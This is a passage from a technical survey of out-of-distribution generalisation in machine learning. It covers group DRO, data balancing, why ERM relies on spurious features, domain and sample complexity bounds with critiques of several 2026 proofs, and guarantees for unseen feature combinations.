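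The choice of groups determines which distributions their mixtures cover. In the original Colored MNIST, colour disagrees with the label in 10% of images in one training environment and 20% in the other. If these two environments are the groups, their mixtures cover only rates between 10% and 20%, where colour predicts the label well. If each pairing of label and colour is a group, the mixtures cover every rate from 0 to 100%. The lowest possible worst-group error is then 25%, which a classifier achieves by using the digit alone. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports a test accuracy on Colored MNIST of only 29.0% for group DRO, apparently with the environments as groups, and 27.9% for ERM.

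The training algorithm keeps a weight for each group. The weights start equal and always add up to 1. Each step has three parts:

1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescale all the weights.
3. Update the network with the gradient of the example's loss, multiplied by the group's weight.

With four groups and η = 0.1, an example with a loss of 2 raises its group's weight from 0.25 to about 0.29, so groups with high losses gain influence. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the parameters averaged over T steps have a worst-group loss within a constant times 1/√T of the lowest possible. The proof does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

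### Why large networks need regularisation

A large network can fit every training example. Its training loss is then close to zero in all groups, so it minimises both the average and the worst-group loss, and group DRO has little left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues found this on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the smallest group is blond men. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are common in contradictions.

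The table gives worst-group test accuracy:

| Dataset | Regularisation | ERM | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty on weights | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
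| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

A strongly regularised network cannot fit every training example, so the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group's *training* images was 35.7% for ERM and 97.5% for group DRO. Regularisation also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, so group DRO keeps most of this advantage on new images.

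The gap remains widest for small groups. In the same Waterbirds experiment, it was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

### Simpler ways to balance groups

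An older approach gives each group the same total weight and trains as usual. If the losses are convex, the group DRO solution always minimises some weighted average of the group losses, but finding the weights is as hard as solving group DRO. If the losses are non-convex, suitable weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points in which group DRO has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while minimising any weighted average gives a worst-case loss of 1.0. Equal group weights worked almost as well as group DRO on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4%), but did worse than ERM on MultiNLI (64.8% against 66.4%).

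Another option is to discard examples at random until every group is the size of the smallest. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared these methods on the same three datasets and a set of online comments. Average worst-group accuracy was 73.5% for ERM, 78.4% for reweighting, 78.8% for discarding and 80.5% for group DRO. Group DRO's lead came from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, discarding averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%, and discarding trained about seven times faster.

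Much of the benefit of group labels came from using them for model selection. All these methods, including ERM, used a validation set with group labels to select the model with the best worst-group accuracy. Selecting by average accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the method. Even ERM reached 85.5% on Waterbirds with group labels in the validation set and extensive tuning. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) goes further by using group labels only on held-out data to weight individual training examples. Its best weights leave the groups unbalanced.

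Balancing can do harm when the outcome really is more common in one group. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) studies weights that make group membership independent of the outcome in the training data. These weights lowered the predicted log-odds for the higher-rate group by 0.26 when it was the minority, but by only 0.07 when it was the majority. The classifier then missed more true cases in that group.

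Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that discarding majority examples works in very large networks even though giving the minority more weight fails. The behaviour of linear classifiers may explain why. On separable data, gradient descent with logistic loss converges to the maximum-margin classifier, the one whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training points. Reweighting does not move the points, so it leaves this classifier unchanged, but discarding points can change it.

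### Why ERM uses a feature it does not need

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, 2020) ask why ERM relies on the background to classify animal photos when the animal's shape already determines the label. They study deliberately easy tasks. The invariant features determine the label, have the same distribution in every environment, and are independent of the spurious feature given the label. The spurious feature takes only two values in training and is not mixed with the invariant features.

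In the easiest case, the invariant feature equals the label, 1 or −1, and the spurious feature agrees with the label with probability p. The maximum-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature for every p below 1, so correlation alone does not explain the failure. Nagarajan and colleagues identify two other causes.

The first is *geometric skew*. A large group usually contains some examples close to the boundary between the classes, and a small group may contain none. Suppose the label is the sign of x₁, and x₂ is 1 or −1 and usually matches the label. The majority examples closest to the boundary have x₁ = ±0.5, but the closest minority examples in the training set have x₁ = ±2.5. For every example to have a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ of the right sign and a size of at least 1, the weights must satisfy

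0.5w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 for the majority, and 2.5w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1 for the minority.

The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest w₁² + w₂² that meets both conditions. Using x₁ alone requires w₁ = 2, which gives a sum of 4. The minimum is 0.89, at w₁ = w₂ = ⅔. The resulting classifier gets all the training examples right, but it misclassifies every new minority example with x₁ between −1 and 1.

Theorem 1 generalises the example. Let r be the length of the shortest weight vector that separates the minority using invariant features alone, divided by the length needed to separate all the training data. If the spurious feature is ±1, its weight in the maximum-margin classifier lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. Here r = 0.4/2 = 0.2, so the bounds are 0.11 and 4. As the minority shrinks, r approaches 0 and the lower bound approaches 1, a weight large enough to cancel the margin of 1 when the spurious feature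 changes sign. When the two lengths are equal, the upper bound is 0. Nagarajan and colleagues observe on real images that the required length grows with the number of examples, but do not prove why.

The second cause, *statistical skew*, arises because training stops after a finite time. At the start, every example has about the same loss, so the first gradient step changes each weight in proportion to its feature's average agreement with the label. In the easiest case with p = 0.9, this agreement is 1 for the invariant feature and 0.8 for the spurious one. Later steps correct the spurious weight very slowly because gradients shrink as the loss falls, as in Ahuja and colleagues' two-bit example. Theorem 2 shows that the spurious feature's share of the score falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, and more slowly for larger p.

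Nagarajan and colleagues isolated statistical skew by building an image set in which every picture appeared once with each value of the spurious feature. They then copied the majority examples until they outnumbered the minority by ten to one. Copying adds no new points, so it cannot create geometric skew, but networks trained on the copied data relied more on the spurious feature. In these easy tasks, linear classifiers do not rely on the spurious feature when both skews are absent.

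### When discarding data helps

Discarding data can improve worst-group error, which seems to contradict learning theory, where more examples normally give tighter guarantees. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) explains the improvement using the tails of the data distribution, which determine how far the most extreme training points lie from their group's centre.

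Suppose a majority class has 10,000 points drawn from a Gaussian with mean −4 and variance 1, and a minority class has 100 points drawn from a Gaussian with mean 4 and variance 1. The maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the largest majority point and the smallest minority point. The largest majority point is typically about 3.7 above its class mean, and the smallest minority point is about 2.3 below its own. The boundary is therefore near 0.7 instead of 0, and the minority's error is about 15 times as high as it would be at 0. Keeping only 100 majority points moves the boundary back to 0, apart from sampling noise.

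The model for groups has an invariant direction, along the vector μ, and a spurious direction at right angles to it, along ψ. Each group has a label y and an attribute a, each either 1 or −1, and its centre is yμ + aψ. All groups have the same round distribution about their centres. Each group with y = a has p training examples, and each of the others has only m.

Let M(n) be the typical largest deviation among n samples. Theorem 6 assumes that

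M(p) − M(m) ≥ 2‖ψ‖, plus small terms for random variation.

Geometrically, this means the minority points lie inside the region of majority points with the same label. The maximum-margin classifier then behaves as if the minority were absent. As p grows, its direction approaches μ + ψ, which uses the spurious feature, and with high probability its worst-group error is higher than that of a classifier trained on balanced groups.

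The theorem explains the direction of the effect better than its size. In the paper's Gaussian example with m = √p, the condition holds only if the classifier's weight on the spurious feature is less than about 12% of its weight on the invariant feature. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so larger effects may occur when it fails.

Discarding data does not help when the distribution has a hard edge. With a uniform distribution, both large and small samples reach almost to the edge, so M(p) − M(m) approaches zero. Theorem 7 shows that ERM then converges to the invariant classifier without discarding anything. In the version with two classes on a line, discarding can do slightly worse, with a probability of at least about 1/16. Chaudhuri and colleagues call the tails that make discarding useful "heavy", but their theorems cover Gaussian-like tails, which are light by the usual definition.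 They do not analyse distributions that are heavy-tailed by that definition, such as the Pareto.

On Waterbirds, retraining only the last layer of a network on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy from 63% to 88%. The gain was almost the same when Chaudhuri and colleagues reduced the network's features to four dimensions before retraining, a setting closer to the theory. The features had longer tails than a uniform distribution, but this does not show that the tails cause the gain.

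*Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (2022) gives another reason why discarding data may do little harm. When class frequencies change, every algorithm has a worst-case excess error of at least n^(−1/3)/600, where n is the number of minority examples. Extra majority data cannot lower this bound, and halving it takes eight times as many minority examples.

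### Using a shortcut without failing

Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, shows that a classifier can come to rely on a spurious feature, or shortcut, without failing on new data. In Li's model, the label, an invariant feature Z and a shortcut S are each 1 or −1. Z has correlation γ with the label in every environment. The shortcut's correlation with the label varies; it averages ρ in training and is ρ′ in the test environment. Li analyses logistic regression trained on unlimited data with a penalty on the squared weights.

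If Z always equals the label and ρ lies between 0 and 1, the classifier gives S a positive weight smaller than Z's, so its error is zero in every environment.

If Z is noisy, the result depends on which feature predicts better in training. When ρ > γ, S receives the larger weight and the classifier always outputs S. Its test error is then (1 − ρ′)/2, compared with (1 − γ)/2 for a classifier that uses only Z. The proof splits the penalised training loss into a function of the sum of the two weights and a function of their difference, and shows that at the minimum the sum is positive and S has the larger weight.

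With γ = 0.55 and ρ = 0.80, ERM learns the shortcut. In a test environment with ρ′ = −0.30, ERM's error is 65%, against 22.5% for the invariant rule. With ρ′ = 0.70, ERM's error is 15%, so the shortcut helps. We cannot tell from the training data alone which of these cases will occur.

The same threshold explains why ERM followed the colour in the two-bit version of the original Colored MNIST (γ = 0.5, ρ = 0.7) and the digit in the two-bit version with less label noise (γ = 0.8, ρ = 0.55). But the model's simplicity limits what it can explain. Its noise-free case has no geometric skew, because it has unlimited data and only four possible inputs.

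### Adapting the spurious feature to a new environment

Ignoring a spurious feature is safe, but it wastes information when the feature is useful in the new environment. In the Colored MNIST test environment, predicting the opposite of what the colour indicated in training gives 90% accuracy, while predicting from the digit's shape gives 75%. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues show how to learn this reversal from *unlabelled* test images, using a method they call Stable Feature Boosting (SFB).

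Their theorem for two classes, 0 and 1, makes three assumptions. The relation between the invariant feature and the label is the same in the test environment as in training. The invariant feature carries some information about the label there. And once the label is known, the invariant and spurious features are independent, as digit and colour are in Colored MNIST. The method then has these steps:

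1. Use the invariant feature to give each test example a provisional label, drawn at random with the predicted probabilities.
2. Train a second classifier to predict the provisional label from the spurious feature.
3. Correct its output for errors in the provisional labels.
4. Combine the corrected prediction with the invariant one.

Let Ŷ be the provisional label, u the spurious feature, and e₀ and e₁ the fractions of provisional labels that are right in classes 0 and 1. Conditional independence means that these fractions do not depend on u, so

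P(Ŷ = 1 | u) = e₁·P(Y = 1 | u) + (1 − e₀)·P(Y = 0 | u).

Solving for the true label gives the correction:

P(Y = 1 | u) = (P(Ŷ = 1 | u) + e₀ − 1) / (e₀ + e₁ − 1).

In Colored MNIST, the digit gives a probability of 0.75 or 0.25 for label 1, so a provisional label drawn with that probability is correct with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. In the test environment, 40% of red images receive provisional label 1. The corrected value is (0.40 + 0.625 − 1)/0.25 = 0.1, which is the true frequency of label 1 among red images. The calculation uses no true test labels, because the invariant classifier's probabilities determine e₀ and e₁.

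For the last step, write logit(p) for log(p/(1 − p)) and s for the invariant feature. Then

logit P(Y = 1 | s, u) = logit P(Y = 1 | s) + logit P(Y = 1 | u) − logit P(Y = 1).

If the digit suggests label 1 with probability 0.75 but the image is red, the combined probability is 0.25, so the prediction becomes 0.

With enough unlabelled test data, the method converges to the best possible predictor from both features, provided the second classifier learns to predict the provisional labels correctly. Even a weak invariant feature is enough, but it requires more data. Without conditional independence, the unlabelled data may not determine which predictor is best. For example, if s and u are independent fair bits, the labels Y = s·u and Y = s·(1 − u) have the same relation to s but opposite relations to u.

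On Colored MNIST, SFB reached 88.1% accuracy, compared with 69.7% for IRM and 89.9% for a network trained on labelled test-environment data. The researchers chose the training settings using test-environment labels, so the result does not show that the whole procedure works without them. Across environments with other colour correlations, SFB was at most 1.7 percentage points less accurate than IRM, and far more accurate where colour was informative. It also reached 88.6% on synthetic data that violate conditional independence, where IRM reached 69.6%. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, ERM, IRM and SFB all scored about 90%. SFB can help only if the invariant predictor is reliable.

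### The limits of group labels

Unlike most invariance assumptions, a low worst-group error can be checked with held-out data. The smallest group limits the precision of this check. With 56 held-out examples in each of four groups, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) gives all four error rates to within about 21 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Narrowing this to 5 points takes about 1,000 examples per group.

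Low error also does not ensure that a model's stated uncertainty is reliable for every group. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, studied classifiers that output a set of possible labels. With one threshold for all groups, an ordinary model's sets contained the true label for 89% of test images overall but only 51% in the worst group. Setting a separate threshold for each group closed most of the gap under every training method they tried.

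The mixture guarantee holds only if the distribution within each group stays the same. If the waterbirds on land in a new environment belong to different species, the error in that group can rise even if the group proportions do not change. A bird photographed on snow belongs to none of the four groups, so the guarantee does not cover it. It also does not cover a known kind of bird on a known background if the two never appeared together in training, because that group has no training loss to minimise. Predicting for such a group requires an assumption about how the features combine.

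## How many domains and samples a guarantee costs, 2020–2026

Theorems that assume infinite data from each environment leave out two sources of error. First, a learner has finitely many examples from each environment, so its estimates of risks and gradients are noisy. Second, it trains on finitely many environments, which may not resemble those where it is later used. If the environments are hospitals, for example, adding patients from the same ten hospitals reduces the first error but not the second.

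### What IRM costs compared with ERM

In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues compare the sample complexity of empirical risk minimisation and IRM, which is the number of training examples needed for a given accuracy. Sampling noise makes exact invariance almost useless, so their version of IRM allows some slack, minimising the training loss among predictors whose average squared gradient is at most s. The learner chooses from a finite set of |H| predictors, L and L′ bound the loss and its gradient, and δ is the allowed probability of failure.

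Under covariate shift, when every environment covers all possible inputs, both methods converge to the same solution, the expected label given the whole input. To get within ν of the lowest possible risk, these numbers of examples are enough:

- **ERM:** (8L²/ν²)·ln(2|H|/δ)
- **IRM:** the larger of (8L²/ν²)·ln(4|H|/δ) and (16L′⁴/s²)·ln(2/δ)

With 1,000 predictors, L = L′ = 1, ν = s = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the sample-size bounds are about 8,500 examples for ERM and 9,000 for IRM. These are upper bounds, so the small difference does not show which method needs fewer examples.

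The methods part ways when a spurious feature is correlated with the noise in the label. This happens if the label causes the feature (anti-causal data) or a hidden variable influences both (confounded data). ERM then uses the feature even with infinite data. In the linear model by Arjovsky and colleagues, IRM gets within a distance √s of the correct weights if it has

(16L′⁴/s²)·ln(2|H|/δ) examples.

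With the same values, that is about 17,000 examples for a distance of 0.32. Halving the distance takes 16 times as many.

More examples alone cannot bring the predictor arbitrarily close to the correct one. The proof assumes a stronger form of general position, in which the environments must constrain every predictor more than √s from the correct one by at least a fixed amount. One of these constraints vanishes as the predictor approaches the correct weights, so any fixed set of environments fails the condition once s is small enough. If the input's mean square is at most 1 in every direction, the condition requires at least 1/(4s) environments, or 25 for a distance of 0.1. It also requires at least as many environments as inputs. For a polynomial relation of degree p between n inputs and the label, the number of environments required grows like nᵖ.

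Ahuja, Wang and colleagues tested the split on four versions of Colored MNIST, with 1,000 to 60,000 training examples. ERM and IRM performed similarly under covariate shift. On the other three versions, ERM did poorly however much data it had, and IRM did better. The confounded version, where the colour depends on whether noise flipped the label, was the hardest. IRM had a test error of 45% on it and ERM 70%, while random guessing would give 50% and a classifier that read every digit correctly would give 25%.

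### Environments as random draws

IRM's guarantee covers every environment that fits its structural assumptions, and in the Gaussian model it requires more training environments than spurious features. Other researchers drop those assumptions and instead assume that training and test environments are random draws from one meta-distribution.

Wang, Wu and Zhang, in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (2024), prove that unlimited data from each environment does not remove the error caused by having too few environments. In their hard case, all environments share the same m inputs, and each input's label in each environment is in effect the result of a biased coin toss. However many examples a learner has from one environment, it sees only one toss per input, so it needs many environments to learn which label is more common for each input.

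Their bound concerns the average error over environments, and how far it exceeds the lowest possible average. For the least favourable coins, this excess is at least

c·√((m − 1)/E)

for any learning algorithm, where E is the number of training environments and c is a constant that the theorem does not specify. The class of classifiers must have a VC dimension of at least m. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With m = 11, an excess error of 0.05 requires at least 4,000c² environments. If the coins are strongly biased, the bound shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/E. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, give a bound in the other direction, an upper limit on the error in unseen domains that depends on the complexity of the model.

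Wang, Wu and Zhang trained networks on Colored MNIST with between 2 and 192 environments. They drew each environment's colour flip rate at random between 0 and 1 and tested at a rate of 0.5. ERM's accuracy rose from 67.0% with four environments to 74.4% with 192, and IRM's rose from 55.0% to 72.9%. A classifier that uses only the digit can reach at most 75%. ERM does well because the random flip rates average 0.5, so colour carries almost no information in a large pooled dataset. The test rate equals this average, so the experiment does not show what happens when colour is strongly reversed.

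A classifier with a low average error can still do badly in many domains. Suppose one classifier has an error of 0.3 in every domain, and another has no error in half the domains and 0.5 in the rest. ERM picks the second because its average error is lower, at 0.25, although it does worse than the first in half the domains. Dwork, Hu and Shao therefore ask for an error of at most τ in all but a fraction γ of domains. They assume only that some classifier in the class has an error in every domain that is below τ by slightly more than α. Their algorithm picks the classifier with the smallest maximum error over the training domains.

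The number of domains it needs depends on a quantity they call the domain shattering dimension, D. This is the size of the largest set of domains with the following property: for every way of splitting the set in two, some classifier has an error below τ − α in all the domains on one side and above τ in all those on the other. With n training domains, the fraction of domains where the algorithm fails is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

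(D·log²n + log(1/δ))/n.

A nearly matching lower bound requires n to be at least D/(16γ), which is 63 domains for D = 10 and γ = 0.01. The proof spreads a probability of 4γ over D rare domains, each with two possible versions, and no single classifier handles both versions well. A learner that has not seen a rare domain can only guess its version, so it has to see about half of them. The two bounds do not match exactly because the lower bound applies to a slightly larger family of domains and a stricter error threshold.

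D is at most a constant times V·log(1/α), where V is the VC dimension, so any class that is learnable in the ordinary sense is also learnable here. If the domains are all similar, D can be as low as 1. The algorithm must also estimate every classifier's error on each domain. A constant times (V + log(n/δ))/r² examples per domain are enough to do this with precision r.

In *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations*, Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai (2022) study a linear structural equation model with n input variables, where each environment results from a random intervention. They prove that with a number of training environments proportional to n⁴/δ′, every representation that is approximately invariant across them remains approximately invariant in a new environment with probability 1 − δ′. Ignoring the constant, this means 100,000 environments for ten variables and δ′ = 0.1.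 If the interventions affect only a few fixed variables with few direct causes, the number needed does not depend on n.

This theorem does not require general position. If two effects cancel in every training environment, the learner may treat an unstable relation as invariant, but the effects will probably also cancel in most new environments from the same source. The guarantee does not cover the rare environments where they don't cancel.

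### Interpolation and extrapolation as a repeated game

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, let the learner improve as new environments arrive. In each round of their game, the learner chooses a predictor, and an adversary then chooses a weighted combination of a fixed set of environments. The learner's loss is the predictor's risk on that combination, and the learner can update the predictor before the next round. The learner's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus that of the best single predictor in hindsight.

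In interpolation, the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so the adversary plays mixtures of environments. If each environment's risk is strongly convex (it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction), no strategy can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than log T. ERM on all the environments seen so far achieves this rate. The constant in the lower bound depends on how much the optimal predictor varies between environments, and is zero if one predictor is optimal in all of them.

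In extrapolation, the weights still add up to 1 but may fall to −a, as in MM-REx. A negative weight subtracts one convex risk from another, which can leave a function that is not convex. For a = 1, let the two risks be β² and β⁴ + ½β², where β is the player's parameter. With weights 2 and −1 they combine to 1.5β² − β⁴, which rises at first as β moves away from 0 and then falls far below zero. A player who stays near 0 misses the low values further out, but if the player moves there, the adversary can switch to β², which is large away from 0. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee that the average regret per round approaches zero against an adversary who reacts in this way.

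Achieving sublinear regret for extrapolation is NP-hard, even if the adversary has to fix all its choices in advance. With unlimited computing power, a noisy version of ERM, which adds a random linear term to the loss before minimising it, reaches a regret proportional to √T, and no method can improve on that rate. Leaving out constants, the regret after 10,000 rounds is about 9 for interpolation and 100 for extrapolation. The two tasks therefore differ much more in the computation they require than in the number of environments.

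ERM is optimal here only in terms of average loss. If the environments vary so much that the invariant predictor is best in hindsight, ERM's average loss approaches that predictor's loss, but the player's loss may be large in the first round where a spurious correlation reverses. That round matters more than the average to a hospital that uses a model once, without retraining. Extrapolation also has a narrow meaning in this game, which is combining environments with weights that may be negative. If the result contains negative probabilities, it does not correspond to any real environment.

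### Can more domains replace examples?

Two papers from September 2026 try to bound the error when each domain supplies few examples. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, gives a criterion for N, the number of examples per domain:

N ≥ 2M²·ln(1/δ)/(e²E) + κV/(em).

Here e is the target for the average excess training loss, measured against each domain's own best classifier, M bounds the loss, κ is a factor that Zheng treats as constant, and m is larger when the labels are less ambiguous. Zheng concludes that adding domains reduces the number of examples needed from each, down to a fixed minimum. With Zheng's illustrative values (M = 1, δ = 0.01, κV = 1 and m = 0.2), ten domains and a target of e = 0.1 require N ≥ 142, and this bound falls towards 50 as the number of domains grows.

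The derivation does not support this, because the criterion drops a positive term. With N = 142, the theorem behind it gives a bound of 0.116, and reaching 0.1 takes 178 examples. The theorem also fails when domains disagree. If half the domains have the opposite labels to the other half, any single classifier has an average excess error of ½, yet the bound approaches zero as N grows. The proof wrongly assumes that one classifier for all domains fits the training data at least as well as a separate classifier for each.

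ERM can learn the predictor with the best average performance from one example per domain (N = 1) if there are many randomly drawn domains, because those examples are an ordinary random sample from the domains' mixture. The fixed minimum is therefore not a general law either. Dwork, Hu and Shao's algorithm needs many examples per domain because it has to estimate the error in each one separately.

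Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, studies training with a penalty of strength λ on the size of the predictor. With suitably scaled inputs and losses, Theorem 7 bounds the difference between the average test-domain risk and the training loss by

(2/(λEN) + β*)·√(ln(1/δ)/(2EN)) + Cρ,

where β* is the smallest change in training loss that any predictor shows when one domain is replaced. With ten domains of ten examples each, λ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and β* = 0, the first term is about 0.02. The last term, Cρ, is proportional to the average distance between training and test distributions, and more data does not reduce it. For a loss between 0 and 1, it makes the bound useless once that distance (the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence) exceeds about 0.35, less than half its maximum of 0.83.

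The small first term is also wrong, because the proof counts the sample size twice. With 100 domains of one example each, and a fixed classifier that is equally likely to be right or wrong in each, replacing one domain changes the average loss by at most 0.01. The paper's Theorem 2 then bounds the chance of an average loss of 0.55 or more by e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. The true chance is about 18%, the same as getting at least 55 heads in 100 fair coin tosses. In the ten-domain example, the standard inequality that the proof starts from would give about 0.77 for a fixed predictor with the same stability, instead of 0.02.

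### The size of the shift in training

*Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (Zheng and Teng, 2026) argues that ERM sometimes does well with only a few training environments because of the degree of shift between them. In the paper's regression example, Y depends on a cause, with noise of variance b, and a spurious variable equals Y plus noise of variance c. Least squares in one environment gives the spurious variable a weight of b/(b + c), so the solution is close to the invariant predictor when c is much larger than b.

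One comparison uses three environments, with c = 1, 2 and 3, and then thirty, with c running from 1 to 30. With b = 1, the pooled regression's weight on the spurious variable falls from 0.33 with three environments to 0.06 with thirty. But with b fixed, that weight depends only on the average of c, so a single environment with c = 15.5 and no shift would give the same weight as the thirty.

Zheng and Teng's Colored MNIST comparison has the same problem. They report that performance improves linearly with the degree of shift. One training set has colour flip rates of 0.1 and 0.5, and the other has rates of 0.1 and 0.2. For ERM, the first set is equivalent to one environment with a flip rate of 0.3, where colour agrees with the label 70% of the time and the digit agrees with it 75%. In the second set, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time. ERM therefore gains less from using colour in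 the first set. The difference between environments can matter in itself only for methods that compare them, such as IRM, which needs that difference to detect that colour is unreliable.

Their Theorem 1 does not establish the effect either. It bounds the share of training domains in which an estimated classifier differs noticeably from the true labelling rule, and the bound falls as a number α rises. But α is only an upper limit on the divergence between domains, so nearly identical domains also satisfy the theorem with a large α. The inequality also applies to any estimate, however bad. Suppose 1,001 nearly identical domains share one labelling rule. A classifier that reverses every label is wrong in all of them, yet with the largest permitted α and δ = 0.05, the theorem implies that it can differ from the rule in at most 4% of them. Fano's inequality, a standard result, contains a very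 similar expression, but there the corresponding term is a lower limit on error.

### Different questions and real conflicts

The sound results differ mainly in which environments may come next and which error they limit:

| Source | New environments | What the result limits | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* | Any that keep the assumed structure | Distance from the invariant weights | 1/s² examples for a distance of √s |
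| Parulekar and colleagues | Random draws | Loss of approximate invariance | n⁴/δ′ environments |
| Wang, Wu and Zhang | Random draws | Average excess error e | At least m/e² environments in the hardest case |
| Dwork, Hu and Shao | Random draws | Fraction γ of domains with high error | D/γ domains, up to logarithms |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Any mixture, in every round | Regret over T rounds | log T |

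These differences explain most of the apparent contradictions. ERM can be optimal for regret over many rounds and still be permanently biased on anti-causal data when the aim is the lowest worst-case risk. Kamath and colleagues showed that two environments are enough to determine which predictors are invariant in the two-bit version of Colored MNIST. This doesn't contradict the lower bound by Wang, Wu and Zhang, because the two-bit model keeps the relation between digit and label fixed, and their hard case has no such structure. Wang, Wu and Zhang go too far in saying that their bound predicts that future algorithms will fail on Colored MNIST, since a bound for the hardest meta-distribution does not apply to every dataset.

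The random-draw guarantees need no assumptions about structure, but they do not cover environments that the meta-distribution never produces. For example, if all the draws have colour flip rates below one half, the guarantees do not cover an environment with reversed colours. The structural guarantees can cover such an environment if the training environments are diverse enough. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) calls the requirement of "sufficient and diverse training domains" impractical and the resulting guarantee weak.

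## Guarantees for unseen combinations of features, 2022–2026

Suppose the training photographs show camels on grass, camels on sand and cows on grass, but never a cow on sand. A photograph of a cow on sand lies outside the training support, although cows and sand each appear in the training data. Group DRO's guarantee does not cover such a group. Since 2022, researchers have proved that a model can predict correctly on such combinations if it is built on the right assumption about how features combine.

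Let S₁, …, Sₘ be the sets of values that m features take in training. Their Cartesian product, S₁ × … × Sₘ, contains every combination of these values, including those absent from training. For example, ten animals and ten backgrounds give 100 combinations. Compositional generalisation means predicting correctly on the whole product after training on part of it. The theory therefore assumes support overlap for each feature separately rather than for the joint input.

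A new feature value, such as snow when no training photograph shows any, falls outside the possible combinations of values seen in training, so a guarantee for it needs other assumptions. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) gives the example of sin x and a long enough Taylor polynomial, which are almost identical between −π and π but diverge outside that range. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that stable extrapolation is possible for certain holomorphic functions (functions that equal a power series near every point).

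The models in this section use all the features and learn what each one contributes, so that they can recombine them, whereas invariance methods look for features to ignore. For example, a program that draws two objects needs the positions of both, so neither position is spurious. Both approaches need something to stay the same between training and test. Here, it is the process that links features to outputs or images. Only the frequencies of the combinations change, and some combinations never occur in training.

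### Additive functions

Suppose f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂), and training supplies three of the four values:

| | z₂ = 0 | z₂ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| z₁ = 0 | 3 | 5 |
| z₁ = 1 | 4 | ? |

Changing z₂ from 0 to 1 adds 2 in the first row. It must add the same amount in the second row, so the missing value is 6. In symbols, f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − f(0, 0). The data determine the sum of f₁ and f₂ but not each function separately, because adding a constant to one and subtracting it from the other leaves the sum unchanged.

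For a larger table, draw a graph with a point for each row, a point for each column, and a line between a row and a column wherever training includes that combination. If the graph is connected, every missing value follows from the observed ones. To find it, take a path from its row to its column, and alternately add and subtract the values along the path. In a 3 × 3 table with observed cells (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 3), this gives

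f(3, 1) = f(3, 3) − f(2, 3) + f(2, 2) − f(1, 2) + f(1, 1).

If the graph falls into separate parts, adding 1 to f₁ and subtracting 1 from f₂ within one part leaves all the observed values unchanged but changes the missing values that link this part to the others. The arrangement of the observed cells therefore matters more than their number. In a 10 × 10 table, 19 well-placed values determine all the others, but 82 can leave the remaining 18 undetermined if one of the 82 shares no row or column with the other 81. Photographs that show only cows on grass and camels on sand also give a disconnected graph.

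Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues give the general rule in *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024). They represent each combination as a list of zeros and ones, with a one marking the value of each feature. The data determine an additive function's value at a new combination if the combination's list is a weighted sum of observed lists, with weights that add up to 1 and may be negative. Mahajan and colleagues call the set of all such combinations the discrete affine hull, and prove that for two features it consists of the Cartesian products of the graph's connected parts.

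With three features, a set of combinations can determine the others even if no two in the set differ in just one feature. If each feature is 0 or 1, the values of f at 000, 011, 101 and 110 determine its values at the other four combinations. For example, f(1, 0, 0) = ½[f(1, 1, 0) + f(1, 0, 1) + f(0, 0, 0) − f(0, 1, 1)].

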